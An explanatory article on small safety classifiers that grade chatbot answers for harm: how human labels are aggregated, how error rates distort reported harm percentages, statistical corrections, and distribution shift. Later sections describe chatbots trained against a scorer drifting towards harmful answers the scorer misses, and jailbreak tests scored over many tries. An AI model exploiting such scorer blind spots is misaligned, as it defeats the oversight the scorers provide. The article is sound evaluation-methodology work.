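# Small Safety Scorers Trained on Human Harm Labels, and What They Lose

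## How human judgements of harm become a small scoring model

A safety scorer is a small classifier that takes a text, usually a chatbot's answer, and returns either a harm score or a label of harmful or safe. Developers and researchers build one by paying people to judge a sample of texts and then training a model to reproduce those judgements. Scorers range from under 100 million to about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small compared with the chatbots whose answers they grade. A finished scorer costs very little to run, so a developer can apply it to every later version of a chatbot and publish the share of answers it marks as harmful.

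Readers treat that share as an estimate of what people would have decided had they read the answers. Its accuracy depends on what is lost between human judgements and the reported share. Annotators disagree about harm, and a single label per text hides the disagreement. Definitions of harm and methods of attacking chatbots change after the training data is finished. A developer who trains a chatbot to get good marks from a scorer can no longer treat those marks as independent evidence.

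### Why developers replace people with a scorer

In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) wanted to measure how many of the 63 million comments on English Wikipedia's discussion pages contained personal attacks. They considered human labelling of a large corpus prohibitively expensive, so they paid crowd-workers to label 115,737 comments, with at least ten people labelling each one. They then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it over all 63 million comments.

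A scorer is also fast. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) reports a median delay of 45 milliseconds for a 102-million-parameter scorer handling 1,000 requests a second on a single specialised chip. Using a scorer also spares people some unpleasant reading. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) notes that human moderators often risk serious psychological harm.

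For benchmarks, the main reason to use a scorer is probably to compare chatbot versions over time. A company's annotators change over the years, so a change in measured harm could come from the chatbot or from the annotators. A frozen scorer always gives the same text the same score, so any change in the percentage of texts scored as harmful must come from the texts. Even then, the texts may be no more or less harmful than before, because the scorer may make different mistakes on them.

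### One answer, from five annotators to a percentage

In an invented example, a user tells a chatbot that their partner is hiding something and asks how to read the partner's messages. The chatbot writes two sentences about trust, then explains that someone who has the unlocked phone for a minute can link many messaging apps to a second device.

The developer has already defined an answer as harmful if it gives practical help with an illegal or abusive act. The definition leaves open whether reading a partner's phone counts as abuse. It excludes answers that are merely cruel, so the final number will never include them.

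The next step is to write the rating instructions, which specify whether annotators see the user's question or only the answer, whether a warning at the top counts in the answer's favour, and whether they can choose "unsure". Here they see both texts and must pick harmful or safe, so they can't record doubt. The wording of the question can also reduce disagreement before anyone measures it. Wulczyn and colleagues tried several phrasings on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but it also discards phrasings that reveal disputes.

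Five annotators read the answer. Each verdict is a *harm annotation*, one person's judgement under written instructions. Three choose harmful, among them someone whose former partner once tracked their phone. Two choose safe, one because they think everybody knows about linked devices and the other because they think the warning was enough. The form records their verdicts but not their reasons. Screening also affects the labels by determining who can annotate. Wulczyn and colleagues removed workers who scored below 70% on test questions with known answers, which excluded roughly the worst 2%. Such a test removes careless people, but it can also remove careful people who disagree with whoever wrote the answer key.

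The developer now has to turn five annotations into one training target. The *majority label* is "harmful", the same label the answer would get if all five annotators had judged it harmful. A *soft label* of 0.6 would keep the split. *Disagreement collapse* is the loss of information about which items people dispute and who disputes them, and it can be permanent. For example, Jigsaw, a Google unit, annotated a multilingual set of Wikipedia comments for toxicity. According to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, each comment has only a 0 or 1 for the majority view, so nobody who downloads the labels can recover the split.

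Training then adjusts the scorer's parameters so that its output *p* moves towards the label *y*. The usual penalty is cross-entropy:

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

The penalty is smallest at *p* = 0.6 with the soft label *y* = 0.6, and at *p* = 1 with the majority label *y* = 1. In practice, though, a scorer is trained on many similar texts, and its score for them ends up close to the average of their labels. Suppose 60% of all possible annotators would call this kind of answer harmful. A majority of a random panel of five would call it harmful about 68% of the time, and in the other 32% the same kind of answer would enter the training data as safe. Majority labels therefore pull the score towards 0.68, while soft labels pull it towards 0.60. If 80% of annotators would object, the two targets are 0.94 and 0.80. Wulczyn and colleagues explain that a model trained on soft labels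 predicts the fraction of annotators who would see an attack, while a model trained on majority labels predicts the probability that most of them would.

The written definition of harm plays no direct part in training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers train traditional safety classifiers on labelled examples, and the classifier has to infer the policy from what the harmful examples have in common. The classifier may infer something other than the policy. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* describes a Jigsaw model that produced false alarms on comments mentioning race, religion or gender, because most training comments with such words were labelled toxic.

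The next version of the chatbot gives a similar answer about the partner's phone, and the scorer returns 0.58. That answer counts as harmful if the threshold is 0.5, but safe if it is 0.7. With the threshold at 0.5, a score of 0.58 counts the same as 0.99. Finally, the developer runs 1,000 test answers through the scorer, finds that 125 score above the threshold, and reports that 12.5% were harmful.

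By then the scorer is judging answers from a model that did not exist when the annotators labelled the data. *Input shift* means that the style of the answers or the method of the attacks has changed, but the right label for any given text has not. *Label drift* means that people would now label the same text differently because norms or instructions have changed. The 12.5% figure does not reflect either change.

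### Two designs and two sources of labels

The older design is an encoder with a classification head. An encoder is a network that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its content, and the head is a small final layer that turns the list into a score between 0 and 1. Lees and colleagues first trained a larger network to reconstruct damaged text, then removed the half that generates text and attached a head that could score toxicity and several subtypes at once. Researchers still use this design. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compares a 395-million-parameter encoder with a model that writes out its reasoning before each verdict, both trained on the same data. The reasoning did not improve accuracy, and the encoder needed roughly a hundredth of the computation. Na cautions that current tests may be too easy for reasoning to improve the results.

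The other design is a small generative language model fine-tuned to generate a verdict. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* describes Meta's version. Software puts the user's prompt, and optionally the chatbot's answer, into a template listing 14 hazard categories. The model then generates "safe", or "unsafe" followed by category codes. Developers who want a numerical score can use the probability the model assigns to the word "unsafe".

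A generative scorer resembles a *prompted judge*, a general-purpose language model that grades outputs under a written prompt without being trained for that task. The scorer, however, is trained on labelled examples. Some products have features of both. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, at 20 and 120 billion parameters, has had safety training but also takes a policy as input each time it runs, which makes definitions easy to change. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still classify more accurately.

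The labels can come from people or from a large model used in their place, and many developers mix the two. IBM had people at the company DataForce annotate prompt-and-response pairs for its Granite Guardian scorers, then added synthetic data. Developers move away from purely human labelling as datasets grow. *Shieldstral* (2026), on a scorer from the French company Mistral, reports 54.1 million training samples, drawn in part from existing safety datasets. If five people each spent thirty seconds on every sample, the labelling would take more than two million hours of work.

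Models also help make the answer keys. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) introduces *GuardZoo*, a benchmark of 32,460 items pooled from nine sources and relabelled by several large models that verify each other, with people adjudicating. If a single model labels the partner's-phone answer, no three-to-two split is ever recorded. Several models might disagree, but their split need not resemble the one among people.

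### How to measure a scorer against people

A developer normally tests a scorer on texts held back from training and treats the human majority labels as correct. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented answers, people label 100 harmful and 900 safe. The scorer flags 80 of the harmful answers and 45 of the safe ones. Throughout, "positive" means harmful.

| Measure | Question it answers | Here |
|---|---|---|
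| False negative rate | Of the harmful texts, how many did the scorer pass as safe? | 20 / 100 = 20% |
| False positive rate | Of the safe texts, how many did it flag as harmful? | 45 / 900 = 5% |
| Recall | Of the harmful texts, how many did it flag? | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| Precision | Of the texts it flagged, how many were harmful? | 80 / 125 = 64% |
| F1 | How high are precision and recall together? | 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71 |
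| Accuracy | How many verdicts match the human label? | 935 / 1,000 = 93.5% |

Accuracy makes the scorer look better than it is, since a program that passed every answer as safe would reach 90%. People call 10% of the answers harmful and the scorer calls 12.5% harmful, so if their verdicts were unrelated they would still match on 0.10 × 0.125 + 0.90 × 0.875 = 80% of answers. The actual match is 93.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance by dividing the gain over chance by the largest possible gain: (0.935 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.675. Krippendorff's alpha applies a similar correction to many annotators who each rate only some of the items. On both scales, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Wulczyn and colleagues obtained an alpha of 0.45 among their annotators, in line with earlier crowd studies of online abuse.

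AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. It needs no threshold. If two harmful texts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three safe ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. Halving every score leaves the ranking and AUROC unchanged, but with a threshold of 0.5, the share of flagged texts drops from 40% to zero. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence for a published percentage that depends on a threshold.

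The reported percentage can also mislead when the scorer's error rates stay the same. Suppose the next chatbot version gives only 20 harmful answers in 1,000. The scorer catches 16 of them and flags 49 of the 980 safe ones, so the developer reports 6.5%. Real harm has fallen by four-fifths, but reported harm has fallen by only about half, and precision has dropped from 64% to 25%. Anyone who knows the scorer's recall and false positive rate can correct the reported share by subtracting the false positive rate and dividing the result by recall minus the false positive rate: (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02. This works only if both rates are right for the new version's answers, and checking that requires a *human audit*, in which people newly label a sample of the scored outputs.

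Gaps this large occur in real data. Attacks made up 0.9% of the comments that Wulczyn and colleagues drew at random, but 11.7% of their full labelled set, which also included comments by users blocked from Wikipedia.

The same researchers also used a fairer standard than a single "correct" label. They split each comment's annotators at random into two groups and measured how well one group's pooled verdict predicted the other's. Their classifier predicted as well as three pooled crowd-workers. This result is respectable for a simple model and applies to Wikipedia comments written between 2004 and 2015.

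### Perspective, the longest-used example

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports that it is used almost two billion times a day, across more than 1,000 partners and 18 languages. Researchers later adopted it to grade language models, but *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) found that Google had retrained it repeatedly, sometimes without notice. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives Perspective's last day as 31 December 2026.

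Perspective API's main score is for toxicity, which *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion. This definition is about manners in conversation, so a polite, well-organised answer explaining how to get into a partner's phone would probably not count as toxic.

Rieder and Skop reconstructed how Jigsaw gathered the labels. Crowd-workers rated comments, including some from Wikipedia discussions, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten people rated each comment without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into one label. A copy of Jigsaw's developer documentation in ModsysML's *Google*, perhaps from another period, gives a somewhat different account. It describes three to ten raters per comment, millions of comments from sources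 such as Wikipedia and *The New York Times*, and a label equal to the share of raters who found the comment toxic. For languages with little forum data, Jigsaw machine-translated labelled English comments, so the label on a Polish training comment could reflect how English readers judged the original.

An early project page from Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, described the score as based on a comment's similarity to comments that people had called toxic. Later documentation, which a user quotes in a forum post on GitHub, made the stronger claim that a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" indicates that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. Under either interpretation, the score does not measure severity, as Rieder and Skop stress, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half the readers miss.

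A score can be read as the share of readers who would see harm only if the scorer was trained on soft labels, and *Ex Machina* gives a practical reason to prefer them. In its best-performing design, soft labels raised the rank correlation between the scores and the share of annotators who saw an attack from 0.59 to 0.68. They also slightly improved prediction of the majority verdict, raising AUROC from 0.959 to 0.966.

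The version Lees and colleagues described in 2022 was an encoder trained on 38 million labelled records, mostly in English. The larger of its two sizes, with 268 million parameters, had an average AUROC of 0.919 across twelve languages and 0.977 in English. On a test of covert toxicity, which includes microaggressions, the same model scored only 0.607, even after extra training for the task.

### Scorers in use in late 2026

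Most scorers that developers now choose between are generative. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark from August, lists the main families and their makers. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares several of the newer versions. It was made in partnership with the chip company NVIDIA, which publishes its own scorers. The table also draws on the makers' descriptions, including NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026).

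| Scorer | Maker | Size or base model | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 billion | Safe or unsafe, with categories |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 0.6 to 8 billion | Safe, controversial or unsafe |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | NVIDIA | built on Gemma 3 4B | Safety labels for prompt and answer |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | IBM | 8 billion | Yes or no to a written criterion |
| Shieldstral | Mistral | 3 billion | Yes or no to a written question |
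| ShieldGemma | Google | built on Gemma 2 | Verdict on a supplied guideline |
| WildGuard | Ai2 | built on Mistral v0.3 | Harmful prompt, refusal, harmful answer |

Older versions stay in use for a long time. *UniGuard* (October 2026) still uses Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard as widely used scorers for comparison. It also reduces every scorer's output to safe or unsafe, so Qwen3Guard's middle verdict, "controversial", has to count as one or the other. Artificial Analysis does the same, and its comparison is narrower than its title suggests because it tested the scorers on 7,232 user prompts and no chatbot answers. A good result there is only indirect evidence that a scorer can grade answers.

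### Three uses of the same scorer

Published percentages come from using a scorer to grade a benchmark. Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw described the standard procedure for toxicity in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*: researchers give a language model the beginnings of sentences chosen to provoke toxic completions, then send the completions to Perspective for scoring. Tests of deliberate attacks work similarly and report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which an attack produced an answer the scorer classified as harmful.

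To filter live traffic, a company places the scorer in front of the chatbot, behind it, or both, and blocks or reviews what it flags. OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers with high recall to pick out content in areas such as biology and self-harm, and passes that content to a larger reasoning model. False positives are tolerable at the first stage because the larger model then checks the flagged content. Jigsaw advised in its documentation against using Perspective for fully automated moderation, because any such model makes mistakes.

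The scorer's third use is to guide a chatbot's training. Developers can remove texts that score as harmful from the training data, as some have done with Perspective, or reward the chatbot for answers that score as safe.

The same errors cause different problems in each job. When a live filter misses a harmful answer, that answer reaches a user. In a benchmark, misses and false alarms cancel out in the total, so a scorer with 20 of each would report the correct rate of 10% despite being wrong about 40 answers. Training rewards the chatbot for any answer with a low harm score, including harmful answers whose wording the scorer fails to catch, and so pushes the chatbot towards those answers. Enough training of this kind leads to *over-optimisation*, where the score keeps improving after the quality it stands for has stopped improving.

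If a developer evaluates a chatbot with the scorer used to train it, or with another scorer trained on the same labels, the evaluation is not independent of the training. The 20% false negative rate in the invented test was for answers written before that training. After training, the chatbot's remaining harmful answers are likely to be the ones the scorer misses, so the benchmark counts them as safe.

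## What measurement theory says is lost

Some of the loss follows from arithmetic and would remain even with careful annotators, a clear definition of harm and perfect training. Its size depends on a few numbers that a developer can estimate.

### What a perfect learner recovers from each kind of label

If *k* of *n* people call a text harmful, its soft label is *r* = *k*/*n* and its majority label *m* is either 1 or 0. *Everyone's Voice Matters* (Wan, Kim and Kang, 2023) measures disagreement as one minus the majority verdict's share, so a unanimous text gets 0 and a seven-to-three split gets 0.3. We can calculate *r* from *m* and this disagreement score together, but not from *m* alone.

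With *h* for the scorer's output, the cross-entropy penalty on each text is

−[*r* log *h* + (1 − *r*) log(1 − *h*)]

for soft labels, and the same expression with *m* in place of *r* for majority labels.

For any label *y*, the slope of this penalty with respect to *h* is (*h* − *y*) / [*h*(1 − *h*)]. The slope is negative when *h* is below *y* and positive when *h* is above *y*, so the penalty is lowest at *h* = *y*. A perfect learner, with enough data and capacity to give every text its own best output, therefore returns *r* in the first case and *m* in the second.

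Suppose three of ten raters belong to one group, and those three find a text harmful while the other seven do not. The soft label is 0.3 and the majority label is 0. An output of 0.3 matches the share of raters who found the text harmful, but under the majority objective its loss is −log 0.7, or about 0.36, while an output of 0 has zero loss. Training therefore pushes the score toward 0, where it no longer reflects the group's objection.

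The soft label keeps the objection but loses the group. If the group makes up a share *w* of the panel, and objections come from a share *a* of its members and a share *b* of everyone else, then

*r* = *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*

Here *w* = 0.3, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Three objectors scattered at random across the panel would give the same 0.3, and a scorer trained on the shares could not distinguish the two texts. The share also depends on how many members of the group are on the panel. One member would give 0.1, while six would give 0.6 and reverse the majority label. A developer can undo this only by storing each annotation with some information about the annotator.

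Applying a threshold then discards much of the information that soft labels keep. At a threshold of 0.5, outputs of 0.3 and 0 both count as safe, so either scorer would give a harmful rate of 0% on 1,000 such texts, even though three in ten annotations marked them harmful. The average soft-label score would be 30%, but benchmarks seldom publish it.

Trained models change in the direction the algebra predicts. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained models both ways on language inference, politeness and image recognition. Soft labels brought the models' outputs 32% closer on average to the spread of human answers, by a standard measure of distance between distributions, without reducing accuracy. Developers can do this without a special training method. Because the penalty is linear in the label, picking one annotator's verdict at random on each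 pass through the data gives the same objective on average as soft labels, as Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) show in *Same Target, Different Basins*. In their image experiments, random picking did better than soft labels when each item had only a few annotations. Harm datasets usually have few annotations per item, and a share computed from five people is a rough estimate.

### From true harm to measured harm

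Suppose next that everyone agrees on what is harmful, and the only problem is the scorer's mistakes. Let *p* be the true share of harmful answers, *s* the detection rate (called recall above) and *f* the false positive rate. The scorer flags a share *s* of the harmful answers and a share *f* of the safe ones, so the measured rate is

*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Epidemiologists have used this equation for decades. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. The estimate is worst when the disease is rare, and harmful answers from a well-trained chatbot are also rare.

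A scorer with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05 might be used to test a chatbot whose answers are harmful 2% of the time. The next version's answers are harmful half as often, but their style raises the false positive rate to 0.08, perhaps because they name a danger while explaining why the chatbot won't help.

| Per 10,000 answers | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 200 | 100 |
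| Harmful and flagged | 180 | 90 |
| Safe but flagged | 490 | 792 |
| Measured harm rate | 6.7% | 8.8% |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 10% |

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can be equally accurate on two equally harmful systems and still make one look worse. In its example, both systems give harmful answers half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet the measured harm rates are 60% and 46%. For this to happen, the judge must catch 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 30% of harmless ones on the first system, and catch 76% and wrongly flag 16% on the second. The paper also cites a reported example in which two different judges often counted a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake they rarely made on other models.

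The direction of the error depends on *p*. The error, *q* − *p*, equals *f* − (1 − *s* + *f*)*p*, which is zero when *p* = *f* / (1 − *s* + *f*). For the scorer in the table's first column, that point is one third. The scorer overestimates harm when *p* is lower, giving 5% even for a chatbot that never gives a harmful answer, and underestimates harm when *p* is higher.

False positives matter most when harm is rare. Pinterest uses a prompted LLM judge to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that if 0.1% of views are violations, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. They tune their prompts mainly to keep the false positive rate low.

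### Correcting the rate, and when the correction fails

Rearranging the equation gives *q* − *f* = (*s* − *f*)*p*, and so

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, also used in the earlier example of 1,000 answers. With each version's own error rates, it gives (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 2% for the older version and (0.0882 − 0.08) / 0.82 = 1% for the newer one.

The correction is undefined when *s* = *f*, since the scorer then flags harmful and safe texts equally often and its flags carry no information. When *s* is only slightly larger than *f*, the small denominator magnifies every error in the other numbers. If *q* is below *f*, the formula gives a negative rate. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that this can happen when the error rates came from a population unlike the one under study.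 In their example, 5.3% of pregnant participants in a survey tested positive for HIV, which the formula corrects to 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mostly because the study that measured the test's false positives included only 32 people without HIV.

Safety scoring has the same weakness. With *s* = 0.9, *f* = 0.05 and *p* = 2%, overstating *f* by one percentage point lowers the corrected rate by about 1.2 points, more than half of the true value, while overstating *s* by ten points lowers it by only about 0.2 points. A thousand human-labelled safe answers would give *f* to within about 1.4 points, so the corrected rate could still be anywhere from about 0.5% to 3.5%.

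A scorer that misses most harm causes a different failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a prompted judge that checked the conversations of automated transaction agents and caught roughly a fifth of the kinds of defect present. On one set of conversations, it reported no defects. The formula can do little to correct a measured rate of zero, and the paper concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge is uninformative about the true rate. Many safety benchmarks report rates close to zero, and readers need to know *s* before they treat those rates as reassuring.

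The most tempting mistake is to reuse error rates from an earlier model. Suppose the developer measured *f* = 0.05 on the older chatbot and uses it for the newer one. The corrected rate is then (0.0882 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 4.5%, but the true rate is 1%. This correction makes the newer version look more than twice as harmful as the older one, whereas the raw scores made it look about a third more harmful.

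*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this pattern in real data, using a prompted judge that marked biology answers as correct or incorrect. Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The judge's raw verdicts placed Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models placed it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval far from zero. The gap *s* − *f* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. When the correction used separate error rates for each model, the interval included zero but ran from −64 to +53 points. A method that used each model's own human labels more sparingly correctly favored Gemma, but its estimate of +14.9 points was about three times the true difference.

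### What a small human audit adds

That last method belongs to a family called prediction-powered inference, which never needs to estimate *s* or *f*. In its basic form, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, the developer scores a very large set of answers, has people label a small random sample of similar answers, and subtracts the scorer's average error on the sample:

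estimate of *p* = (share flagged in the large set) − (share flagged in the audit − share people call harmful in the audit)

The first term averages *q* and the bracket averages *q* − *p*, so their difference averages *p*. The estimate is therefore unbiased however bad the scorer is, provided that the audited answers come from the same source as the large set and the scorer was not trained on the audit labels.

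Suppose the newer chatbot gives 100,000 answers and the scorer flags 8.8% of them. People label a random 1,000 of those answers and call 10 harmful, while the scorer flags 88 of the same 1,000. The scorer's average error is therefore 7.8 percentage points, and subtracting that from 8.8% gives an estimated harm rate of 1.0%.

The audit alone would also have said 1.0%, so it is fair to ask what the other 99,000 scores contributed. In this case they made things worse. The standard error of the audit alone is about 0.31 points, and the standard error of the combined estimate is about 0.86, because every false positive adds noise to the measured error. A refinement fixes this by giving the scorer a weight λ:

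estimate of *p* = (share people call harmful in the audit) + λ × (share flagged in the large set − share flagged in the audit)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the scorer. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight λ, so the developer can choose the one that gives the smallest error. With a very large scored set, the best weight is *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *f*) / [*q*(1 − *q*)]. Here that is about 0.1, and the standard error falls to 0.30, so the 100,000 scores add as much precision as roughly 90 extra human labels. The scores would help far more on a test where harm is common. If 30% of answers were harmful, with *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.02, an audit of 1,000 answers would be as precise as 7,500 human labels without a scorer.

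*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. If a chatbot's accuracy is the share of its answers that are safe, the newer version is 99% accurate, while the scorer judges 92% of that version's answers correctly. On this definition, the limit applies to most well-behaved chatbots and most scorers.

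The Rogan–Gladen correction also has a break-even point. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works out when it beats using the same human labels directly on the test answers. For a scorer that is right 95% of the time on both harmful and safe texts, the correction wins only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers, none of the seven judges tested was good enough for the correction to win at any true rate. On an easier benchmark, one judge was good enough for it to win at some true rates.

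A developer who wants to measure rare harm can get more from a scorer by letting it choose what people read. Dobi and colleagues do something similar with Pinterest's risk models, which influence how likely an item is to enter the sample but never decide its label. In the running example, people could label 500 of the flagged answers and 500 of the unflagged ones. The developer would then multiply the share harmful in each half by the size of the group it came from:

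0.0882 × 10.2% + 0.9118 × 0.11% = 1.0%

The standard error is now about 0.18 points, the same as 3,000 labels on randomly chosen answers would give. The unflagged half is essential because the scorer's misses can only be found there.

### Four changes that can look alike in the scores

Every correction so far assumes that something has stayed the same since people last labelled texts. Let *x* be a text, *y* the verdict people would give and *z* the scorer's verdict. Then *P*(*x*) describes how often each text occurs, *P*(*y* | *x*) how people would label a given text, and *P*(*z* | *x*) how the scorer would. The detection rate *s* is the chance that the scorer flags a harmful text, and *f* is the chance that it flags a safe one.

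| Change | What moves | What stays | Can a fixed test set reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input shift | *P*(*x*), including what harmful or safe texts look like | *P*(*y* given *x*), *P*(*z* given *x*) | No |
| Change in prevalence | *P*(*y*), the proportion of harmful texts | What harmful and safe texts look like, so also *s* and *f* | No |
| Label drift | *P*(*y* given *x*) | *P*(*x*), *P*(*z* given *x*) | Only if people label it again |
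| Changed scorer | *P*(*z* given *x*) | *P*(*x*), *P*(*y* given *x*) | Yes |

A frozen scorer always gives the same text the same score, so steady accuracy on a fixed test set is no evidence that the scorer still works. Repeating the test can only detect that someone has altered the scorer, and only if the alteration affects texts like those in the set.

A change in prevalence is the mildest of the four, but it still makes some corrections fail. Suppose people audit a scorer on a set of deliberate attacks where 30% of answers are harmful, with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05. The scorer flags 30.5%, so its average error is half a percentage point. The developer then scores ordinary traffic, where 2% of answers are harmful, and measures 6.7%. Subtracting the old average error leaves 6.2%, three times the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives exactly 2%, because it relies only on *s* and *f*,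 which have not changed. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

Input shift can change *s* and *f*, as the newer chatbot's style did in the table above. After such a shift, no correction based on an old audit can be trusted, and the measured rate doesn't show whether a shift has happened. A rise from 6.7% to 8.8% could mean that harm halved while *f* went up to 0.08, or that harm more than doubled, to 4.5%, while *f* stayed at 0.05. The measured rate depends on the harm rate, *s* and *f*, all of which are unknown after a shift, so people have to label some new answers.

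Label drift doesn't change the scores, because the scorer and the texts stay the same. Suppose norms tighten, and people now call 4% of the older chatbot's answers harmful instead of 2%. If the scorer flags the newly harmful answers as rarely as it flags safe ones, the measured rate stays at 6.7% and the false positive rate stays at 5%, but the detection rate falls from 90% to 47.5%.

These changes often happen together. A new attack brings new wording, a different success rate and sometimes a dispute about whether the result counts as harm. A fresh audit of current answers under current instructions still gives a valid rate for today. To find out why the rate changed, the developer also has to have people relabel some of the old texts.

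### Many tries at the same request

Tests of deliberate attacks often allow many attempts and count a request as a success if the scorer flags any answer. If none of the answers is harmful and the scorer's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in *N* tries is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

For *f* = 1%, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates a 39.5% chance of at least one false positive after 50 tries. After 100 tries, the chance is 63%, so a scorer with an excellent false positive rate on single answers would count the attack as successful on most requests even if it had worked on none. To keep the chance under 5% after 100 tries, *f* would have to be about 0.05%.

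The formula assumes that the scorer's mistakes are independent, which is a strong assumption. Suppose the scorer wrongly flags 10% of safe answers to one request in ten, and never wrongly flags answers to the rest. The average false positive rate is still 1%, but after 100 tries only about 10% of requests have a false success, because the mistakes are concentrated in the same few requests. An attack that uses the scorer's output to guide its next attempt could produce more false successes than the formula predicts, since it searches for mistakes rather than finding them by chance. Nguyen and colleagues advise testing the scorer on the whole procedure, including the choice of the best answer. In practice, people would relabel the chosen answers.

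True successes accumulate by the same formula, so comparing tests with different numbers of tries is misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one method scored 89% with 392 answers per request and another scored 31% with one. A method that succeeds on 1% of answers would reach 98% with 392 tries. The researchers also sent 160 requests, with no attack, to an older Llama model 50 times each, and their judge counted at least one success for 83% of the requests.

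### Picking the answers with the best scores

Developers also choose the best of many answers when they use a scorer to filter training data or reward a chatbot. Let *V* be an answer's true safety, *E* the scorer's error and *S* = *V* + *E* the score, with higher meaning safer. Suppose that *V* and *E* are independent and Gaussian (following the bell curve), with averages of zero and variances *v* and *e*.

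Because the error is unrelated to true safety, the covariance of *V* with *S* is just *v*, while the variance of *S* is *v* + *e*. For Gaussian quantities, the average of one given the other is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance:

average true safety at score *S* = *S* × *v* / (*v* + *e*)

A fraction *v* / (*v* + *e*) of an apparent gain is real. If errors vary as much as true safety does, half the gain is real. If the standard deviation of the errors is half that of true safety, 80% of the gain is real. With *v* = *e* = 1, the best-scoring of 100 answers has an average score of 3.5 and an average true safety of 1.8. For the best of 10,000, the figures are 5.4 and 2.7. The score overstates the improvement in both cases, but choosing from more answers still produces a safer one on average.

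That reassurance depends on very large errors being extremely rare. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large one shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the size grows. As a simplified example, suppose the scorer makes no error on most answers, but one answer in a thousand hits a blind spot that adds 10 points to its score. Among 100 candidates there is usually no such answer, and the winner's true safety averages 2.3. Among 1,000 there usually is one, and it wins whatever its content, so the top score rises while the winner's average true safety falls to 1.4.

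Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if errors are independent and sufficiently light-tailed, and true safety has no upper limit, raising the score required for selection raises the average true safety of the selected answers without limit. They also prove that if errors are heavy-tailed and true safety is not, this average eventually falls back to that of answers picked at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that with power-law errors, a common heavy-tailed kind, the score and the goal can even become negatively correlated.

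Simulations in *Whether or Where?* (2026) match this. With Gaussian errors, true quality kept rising up to the largest test, which picked the best of 512 candidates. With clearly heavy-tailed errors, it peaked and then fell. Ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of this failure. In a variant where some answers had larger errors than others, selection backfired even though the score still ranked answers correctly up to 83% of the time. A validation study on typical texts contains few of the extreme errors that decide the outcome.

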